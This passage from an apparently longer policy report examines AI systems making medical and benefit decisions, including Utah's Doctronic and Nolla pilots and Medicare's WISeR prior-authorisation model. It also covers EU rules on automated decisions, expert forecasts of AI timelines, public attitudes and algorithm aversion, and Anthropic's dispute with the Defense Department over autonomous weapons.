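On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members said they learned of the pilot only after it had started. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh assessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That is a reasonable answer about the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's worry about later phases, in which prescriptions go out before a doctor has seen them.

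Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued two weeks later, explains that Surescripts shows which prescriptions a patient has filled but lacks much of what a full medical record contains. The record might include falling blood pressure, worsening kidney tests, a new pregnancy, or a diagnosis of bipolar disorder that makes an antidepressant risky. Without that record, the software depends on the patient to mention such things, and the British chatbot experiment showed how much people leave out.

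The memo's main defence is that ordinary renewals often rely on no more information than the software has. Covering doctors work through queues of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests, and Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from their own records. This is the right kind of comparison, since the alternative to the software is a hurried doctor. But the memo concedes that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist sees the patient and may remember them, and a full record matters most in managing a chronic disease.

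The memo recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, but not require either. One reason it gave was that the list of eligible drugs already excluded those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the memo also proposed a recent blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, and laboratory values on file for three drugs that prevent blood clots. It proposed removing flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, from the list. These precautions are sensible, but they undermine the claim that records would add little for the remaining drugs.

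Supporters of the pilot point to the harm from missed medication. The memo cites an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year linked to people not taking their drugs as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30 percent of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. He included people who can't afford the drug in that figure, so faster renewals could prevent only some of it. In its own update, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

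### Relaxing the review

The decision that the software is safe enough for the second phase rests on a few hundred cases. If 250 renewals produced no dangerous mistakes, that would show only that the rate is probably below 1.2 percent. The second phase provides more evidence, since 1,250 renewals without a dangerous mistake would lower that limit to about 0.24 percent. The third phase could easily miss a rare problem. If the software made one dangerous renewal in 1,000 and handled 1,000 a month, doctors checking 5 to 10 percent of renewals would take 10 to 20 months, on average, to see a dangerous one.

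Doctronic also has a reason to want fewer escalations, because each one takes a doctor's time. Its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing which escalations were overly cautious. That would help the 87 patients in 1,000 whom the software held up unnecessarily. But unless the software also got better at telling the cases apart, it would approve more of the other 193 it escalated. In its data sheet, the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

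Utah has since gone further with other companies. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Its app selects the treatment using photographs of the patient's face and a medical history. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400. Choosing a first treatment takes more judgement than renewing an old one, but the stakes are lower because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

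To advance a phase, Nolla must reach 95 percent agreement with its reviewers and never miss a case in which the patient should not have the drug at all, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic would fail the same 95 percent test on its 91 percent figure and pass it on its 97 percent figure, so regulators have to specify which kind of agreement counts. How much the second condition shows depends on how many such patients the app sees. If ten of the first 100 patients should not have the drug and the app catches all ten, it could still miss up to about a quarter of such cases among later patients.

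### A Medicare request through WISeR

Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model uses AI for prior authorisation, in which a doctor needs the insurer's permission before giving a treatment. It is a six-year pilot in Washington, Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma and Texas. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the pilot covers 15 treatments, including steroid injections into the spine for pain, skin substitutes and keyhole surgery on the knee. Traditional Medicare seldom required prior authorisation before WISeR.

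The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, chose treatments that it says doctors often overuse or that have a history of fraud and waste. The case for acting is fairly strong. An official advisory commission estimated that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit. Unnecessary procedures also carry risks, so correctly refusing one can protect the patient as well as save money.

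A doctor uploads the reasons for the treatment to an online portal, and a technology company's AI assesses them. CMS assigned a different company to each state. The AI can approve a request, but a clinician at the company must review any request it recommends refusing. CMS says doctors should have an answer within 72 hours.

Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, has a narrowing of the lower spine that makes standing painful. His doctor planned a minor procedure that included a steroid injection. Medicare refused to approve the injection three times, even though his doctors sent more documentation. After the third refusal, he learned that AI had been involved. "It's not even another person at the other end?" he asked. Under WISeR's rules, a person should have reviewed the refusals, but neither he nor his doctors could tell whether the reviewer had studied his file or just confirmed the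 software's answer.

His account can't show whether the refusals were wrong, since that depends on medical details that a news report doesn't contain. Complaints about delay are easier to assess because they can be compared with the promised 72 hours. Jeb Shepard of the Washington State Medical Association told Knowles that some patients had waited four weeks or more, which is over nine times as long. He represents doctors, who have their own reasons to dislike prior authorisation, and a few long waits don't show how long patients typically wait. But a month's wait is a serious harm to an 83-year-old in constant pain, even if the request is eventually approved.

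### Which mistakes people notice

If WISeR wrongly refuses a treatment, the patient and the doctor learn of the refusal at once and can object. But a patient whose drug is wrongly renewed by Doctronic's software gets what they asked for and has no reason to complain. If their kidneys deteriorate over the next six months, they may never connect the damage to the renewal. The lack of reported incidents in Utah is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Complaints about WISeR are also weaker evidence of error than they appear, because patients whom it refuses correctly may also complain.

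Some wrong refusals stay hidden too, because a doctor who expects a refusal may stop asking and a patient may give up after the first one. Counting appeals would miss both cases. It would be better to have independent doctors judge a random sample of approved and refused requests without knowing the outcomes. The same method would work in Utah, where the independent reviewers could examine approvals as well as objections.

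How a company is paid affects which mistakes its system makes. Under terms that CMS published in 2025, the WISeR companies receive a share of the spending that their reviews prevent, adjusted for quality. Suppose 1,000 doctors' requests for a $5,000 procedure include 100 that are unnecessary, and the company receives 10 percent of the savings. With a cautious setting, the software and its reviewers refuse 60 requests, 45 of them unnecessary. With a stricter setting, they refuse 200, 85 of them unnecessary. The model is equally good at distinguishing necessary from unnecessary requests in both cases, but the stricter setting increases the company's income from $30,000 to $100,000 and the number of patients wrongly refused from 15 to 115.

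The quality adjustment could remove this temptation if it penalised wrong refusals heavily enough. Without such a penalty, a better model would not necessarily mean fewer wrong refusals, because the company could still gain by refusing doubtful cases. Doctronic's $4 fee creates a much smaller incentive to approve renewals, since a renewal brings in money and an escalation takes up a doctor's time. In both programmes, the company's own reviewers are supposed to catch its software's mistakes, but the company benefits if they approve what the software recommends.

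### Who may decide, by law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right to avoid solely automated decisions with significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result. The rules for decisions based on health data are stricter.

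Neither American programme is subject to this law, but both help show what it would cover. Doctronic's third phase would be solely automated for most patients, though a company could offer such a service in Europe to people who explicitly agreed to it. A WISeR refusal would fall outside the article if the clinician really considered the case, but a signature alone might not be enough. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score could itself count as an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it.

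The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding the system's limits, staying alert to automation bias, and being able to override or stop it. This requirement now applies from December 2027. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare, so a European version of WISeR would probably be included. The Act does not require a person to approve each decision, so a system that acts first and lets a supervisor intervene could comply if the supervision is effective.

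Utah makes room for automated decisions through a 2024 statute that lets the state's AI office suspend specified rules for a particular product while it collects data. Doctronic's agreement lasts 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and can be extended once, by up to 12 months. The state has promised only not to enforce some of its own rules. Holland & Knight point out that federal law still applies and that the agreements for the three newer pilots don't protect anyone from lawsuits. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

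Responsibility for a mistake is less settled. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a May memo, the state proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals, reasoning that the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance covering the AI. At Nolla, each prescription carries a clinician's name even though no clinician writes it.

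Utah's waiver is temporary, and state officials have asked the licensing board to help them assess about 40 further proposals and several long-term models. One model would keep AI under a doctor's supervision. Another would license the software much as states license doctors, after training that the FDA evaluates and a "digital residency" that the state monitors.

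## What experts forecast and what people accept

In the summer of 2022, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts whether AI systems in 2035 would let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions that matter in their lives. Pew's *The Future of Human Agency* reports that 540 developers, executives, policy specialists, academics and activists responded. Fifty-six percent said no and 44 percent said yes.

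Those who said no mostly pointed to incentives and habit. Companies and governments own the most powerful systems and may gain little by letting users overrule them. Paul Jones, an information scientist, noted that people can override a search engine's defaults but mostly don't.

Those who said yes expected laws and markets to protect human control. Robert Atkinson, who runs a technology think tank, argued that a company could not sell a decision system that failed to improve people's lives. His argument is persuasive for a navigation app, which users can easily replace, but much less so for WISeR, where Medicare picked the companies and the patient has no say. Jon Lebkowsky, a digital strategist, expected people to keep some role in any decision about life and health that needs nuanced judgement.

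In Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life*, the futurist Jamais Cascio suggested that people in 2035 would mostly believe, wrongly, that they were in control, because they would choose freely among options that a system had already narrowed. A doctor who picks one of three drugs shortlisted by software, which is level 3 of the ten-level scale, still makes the decision but may never consider a drug the software left out.

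The 56 percent is the share of respondents who said no, not the probability that people will lose easy control. If all 540 had put that probability at 55 percent, every one of them would have said no. Pew calls the canvass nonscientific because the respondents were not a random sample, and a different list of invitees could have reversed the majority. Elon University's *Credited Responses* (2023) also describes the 44 percent as people who "hope or expect" that humans will keep control, so some of them may have been stating a hope rather than a forecast. All 540 respondents answered a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

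### Forecasts from 2026

More recent forecasts give dates for defined milestones. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on a panel that the Institute surveyed in April and May. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report, covers a survey that the research group AI Impacts published in September. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its forecasts on 10 November. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, gives his own estimates in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten).

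| Forecaster | Milestone | Central estimate | Ability or use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Most panelists agree that a system on sale outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Ability |
| AI Impacts researchers | Unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Ability |
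| AI Impacts researchers | For any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply | 2098 | Ability |
| Lifland and colleagues | An AI company would rather keep its AI researchers and no people than have the best human researchers and no AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Ability, judged by a hypothetical choice |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | Even odds of less than 10 years after AI could do 90% of them | Use |

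Only Alexander's estimate directly concerns the delegation claim, and he bases it on a loose analogy with personal computers. They took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs, and he thinks AI has so far spread faster. He gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, so widespread use might come in the early 2040s. Even then, someone else might have to approve some of the decisions in a job done by AI.

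The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that the milestone will arrive before 2100, which its experts gave an 80 percent chance. Without that assumption, the median is about 2057. An overall chance of 50 percent requires a 62.5 percent chance under the assumption, which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 (50 percent) and 2065 (75 percent).

The two dates from AI Impacts are hard to reconcile. If AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people, machines could presumably be built to do every occupation, yet the second date is 56 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes a similar gap in the previous survey to the time needed for economic deployment. But the question was only whether machines "could be built", so respondents who followed the wording were not forecasting use. Portfolio reports that the researchers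 themselves find the size of the gap unclear. 2042 deserves little weight as a date, because a change of wording can move the answer by half a century.

The sample also has limits as a basis for forecasting frontier AI. About 10 percent of the invited researchers replied, leaving 1,580 usable responses. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because AI Impacts drew its list from journals and conferences where those companies now publish less. The respondents answered in December 2024, before most of the progress described in this report.

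The AI Futures forecast has the opposite weakness, because it depends heavily on one recent piece of evidence from inside one company. Lifland and colleagues take METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, and use that figure in their model. They also extrapolate simpler trends, which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they see a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

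The forecast depends partly on "research taste", the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. In the model, AI's research taste rises along a trend, and in the median run it equals a median researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful, or with the view of most of the OpenAI researchers that people were still better at choosing ideas. If AI's taste is further behind than in the model, or improves more slowly than its coding, the forecast date becomes later.

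Even sympathetic readers are more cautious. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people treat a possibility as the expected outcome. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the most alarmed forecasters belong to a small circle, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they had formed their opinions independently. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the alarmed forecasters, asking for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

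### How their earlier forecasts did

The Institute's panel has underestimated how quickly AI improves on benchmarks. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that the best 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same experts gave 2030 as their median year for an eight-hour horizon, and superforecasters gave 2028. Reaching eight hours from Mythos's result would take fewer than one and a half doublings, or about ten months even at METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months. The experts' date therefore implies that progress on this measure will soon slow sharply.

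Nobody can yet score the AI Impacts forecasts for accuracy, but the revisions weakly suggest that the researchers have been too slow to update. The median year for AI that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. Forecasters who use their evidence well should sometimes move their dates later as well as earlier, and these dates have only moved earlier. The evidence is weak because there have been just three revisions and each survey had a different sample.

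The AI Futures Project has forecast AI progress that was too fast and, later, too slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. The group's next forecasts were too cautious, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group now believes AI was producing a speed-up by November that had less than a 4 percent chance in August under even Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive.

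In their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also acknowledged a more basic problem. They wrote that it was unclear what time horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. A forecaster could therefore extend METR's trend line correctly and still not know when a company could do without its programmers.

Forecasters' accuracy about the near future has not settled who is right about the longer term. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups can agree on next year's benchmark scores while disagreeing by decades about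 when human-level AI will arrive.

### Normal technology or a race

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability study, made the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate inventing a method from making products, first using those products, and reorganising work around them. Laboratories can speed up the first stage, but the later ones depend on how fast people and institutions change. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

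They expect AI adoption to be slowest in high-stakes uses, because an institution has to show that a system is safe in the setting where it will be used. Waymo's record fits this well, since safe driving on surface streets did not show that its cars could handle closed freeway lanes. On this view, a hospital would learn even less from Waymo's record about whether an AI system is safe to use there.

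Kokotajlo and others who expect rapid change reply that an AI able to do any expert's work could also do the work of adoption, such as writing the safety case, redesigning procedures and training staff. They also expect competition to push reluctant institutions to adopt AI. Cascio made a similar point in the Pew essays, predicting that AI will take charge and human guidance will shrink where moving first brings an overwhelming advantage. For example, an army or a trading firm that waits for a person to approve each decision may lose to a faster rival.

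The essay's defenders can answer that companies also lose out to competitors when their systems fail. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was competing with Waymo until one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. Some evidence also takes time to collect however capable the AI is, such as whether patients are still alive after five years.

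The slow view is weakest in assuming that institutions will wait for evidence. Medicare launched WISeR without first publishing results showing that it refused the right requests. Australia automated its debt collection with much simpler software and very little proof. People also bypass institutions, for example by asking a chatbot about chest pain. Requiring AI to be shown safe in each domain is good advice, and Waymo's regulators have largely done so, but a government trying to save money may not.

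The two camps agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. In a joint statement in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until much stronger systems existed, and that those systems would not be normal if companies deployed them soon. They also agreed that AI should not yet make important decisions or control critical systems. They still disagree mostly about the capability claim. Naam, arguing the sceptical side, notes that under influential forecasts AI should be doing tasks next year that would take a person years.

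### What people say they would accept

The public is less optimistic about AI than experts are. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) asked a comparable question and got lower figures, with 33 percent of AI practitioners and 10 percent of the public giving a positive answer. The percentages depend on whom researchers ask and how, but the gap appears in both surveys.

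Experts are also more optimistic than the public about how AI will affect people's decisions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 58 percent of experts thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 37 percent of the public. Another 39 percent of the public thought it would make people worse at them.

None of these questions is about whether someone would let AI decide. Pew came closer in December 2022, when it surveyed a random sample of about 11,000 American adults. Sixty percent said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Forty-one percent opposed letting AI review job applications, and 71 percent opposed letting it make the final hiring decision. These answers predate most people's experience with chatbots. In a 2025 Pew survey, most Americans accepted at least a small role for AI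 in searching for fraud in benefit claims, though flagging a claim is very different from refusing it.

Believing that AI is good enough is also different from wanting it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asks respondents whether AI will manage medical treatment as well as human doctors in 10 to 20 years, and then whether they would still want a human doctor. Someone can consistently say yes to both. More evidence of accuracy would not change that person's preference, because they want something else from the doctor, perhaps someone to be accountable for the decision.

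### Algorithm aversion and actual use

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion, people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it makes fewer mistakes than a person. In one experiment, participants forecasting how well business students would do chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on human judgement, and their choice affected their pay. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate, and they forgave people for larger errors.

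In a later study, the same researchers let participants adjust the model's forecasts slightly, and far more of them chose to use it. How much they could adjust the forecasts made little difference. This should worry anyone who treats human sign-off as a safeguard, because the ability to make small changes may be enough to make people comfortable with a system, even when those changes are too small to correct serious errors.

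Not everyone is averse to algorithms. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that ordinary people gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person. Experienced national-security forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight, which made their forecasts less accurate. Much seems to depend on whether people have seen the system fail. They may show automation bias toward a system whose mistakes, such as wrongly renewed prescriptions, stay hidden, while they are averse to a safer one whose rare mistakes make the news.

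Polls are therefore a poor guide to what people will do. In repeated surveys by the American Automobile Association, most American drivers have said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, yet Waymo has plenty of passengers. Some of that contrast arises because nervous people don't book rides. Similar selection may explain some of the extra freedom that experienced users give Claude Code, since people who disliked the results may have stopped using it. Still, both cases show that delegation can grow quickly while most people remain uneasy, as long as enough of them find it convenient. Where an institution chooses the system, as Medicare did, the unease of the people affected may not slow delegation at all.

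### A developer's refusal

Developers sometimes set limits of their own. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. He did not rule out such weapons permanently and acknowledged that they might prove important for national defence. Because his objection was about reliability, better systems could in principle overcome it.

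The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. It said it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier should not restrict the military's lawful uses of a product. Its standing policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each strike. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. The government then ordered federal agencies to stop using its models and moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

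Anthropic gains from a reputation for caution, but it risked government business by saying its product wasn't good enough, so the statement deserves more weight than a developer's usual claims about its models. The government's response is evidence on the delegation claim because a customer powerful enough to punish a refusal can press for wider use before the developer thinks the system is ready.
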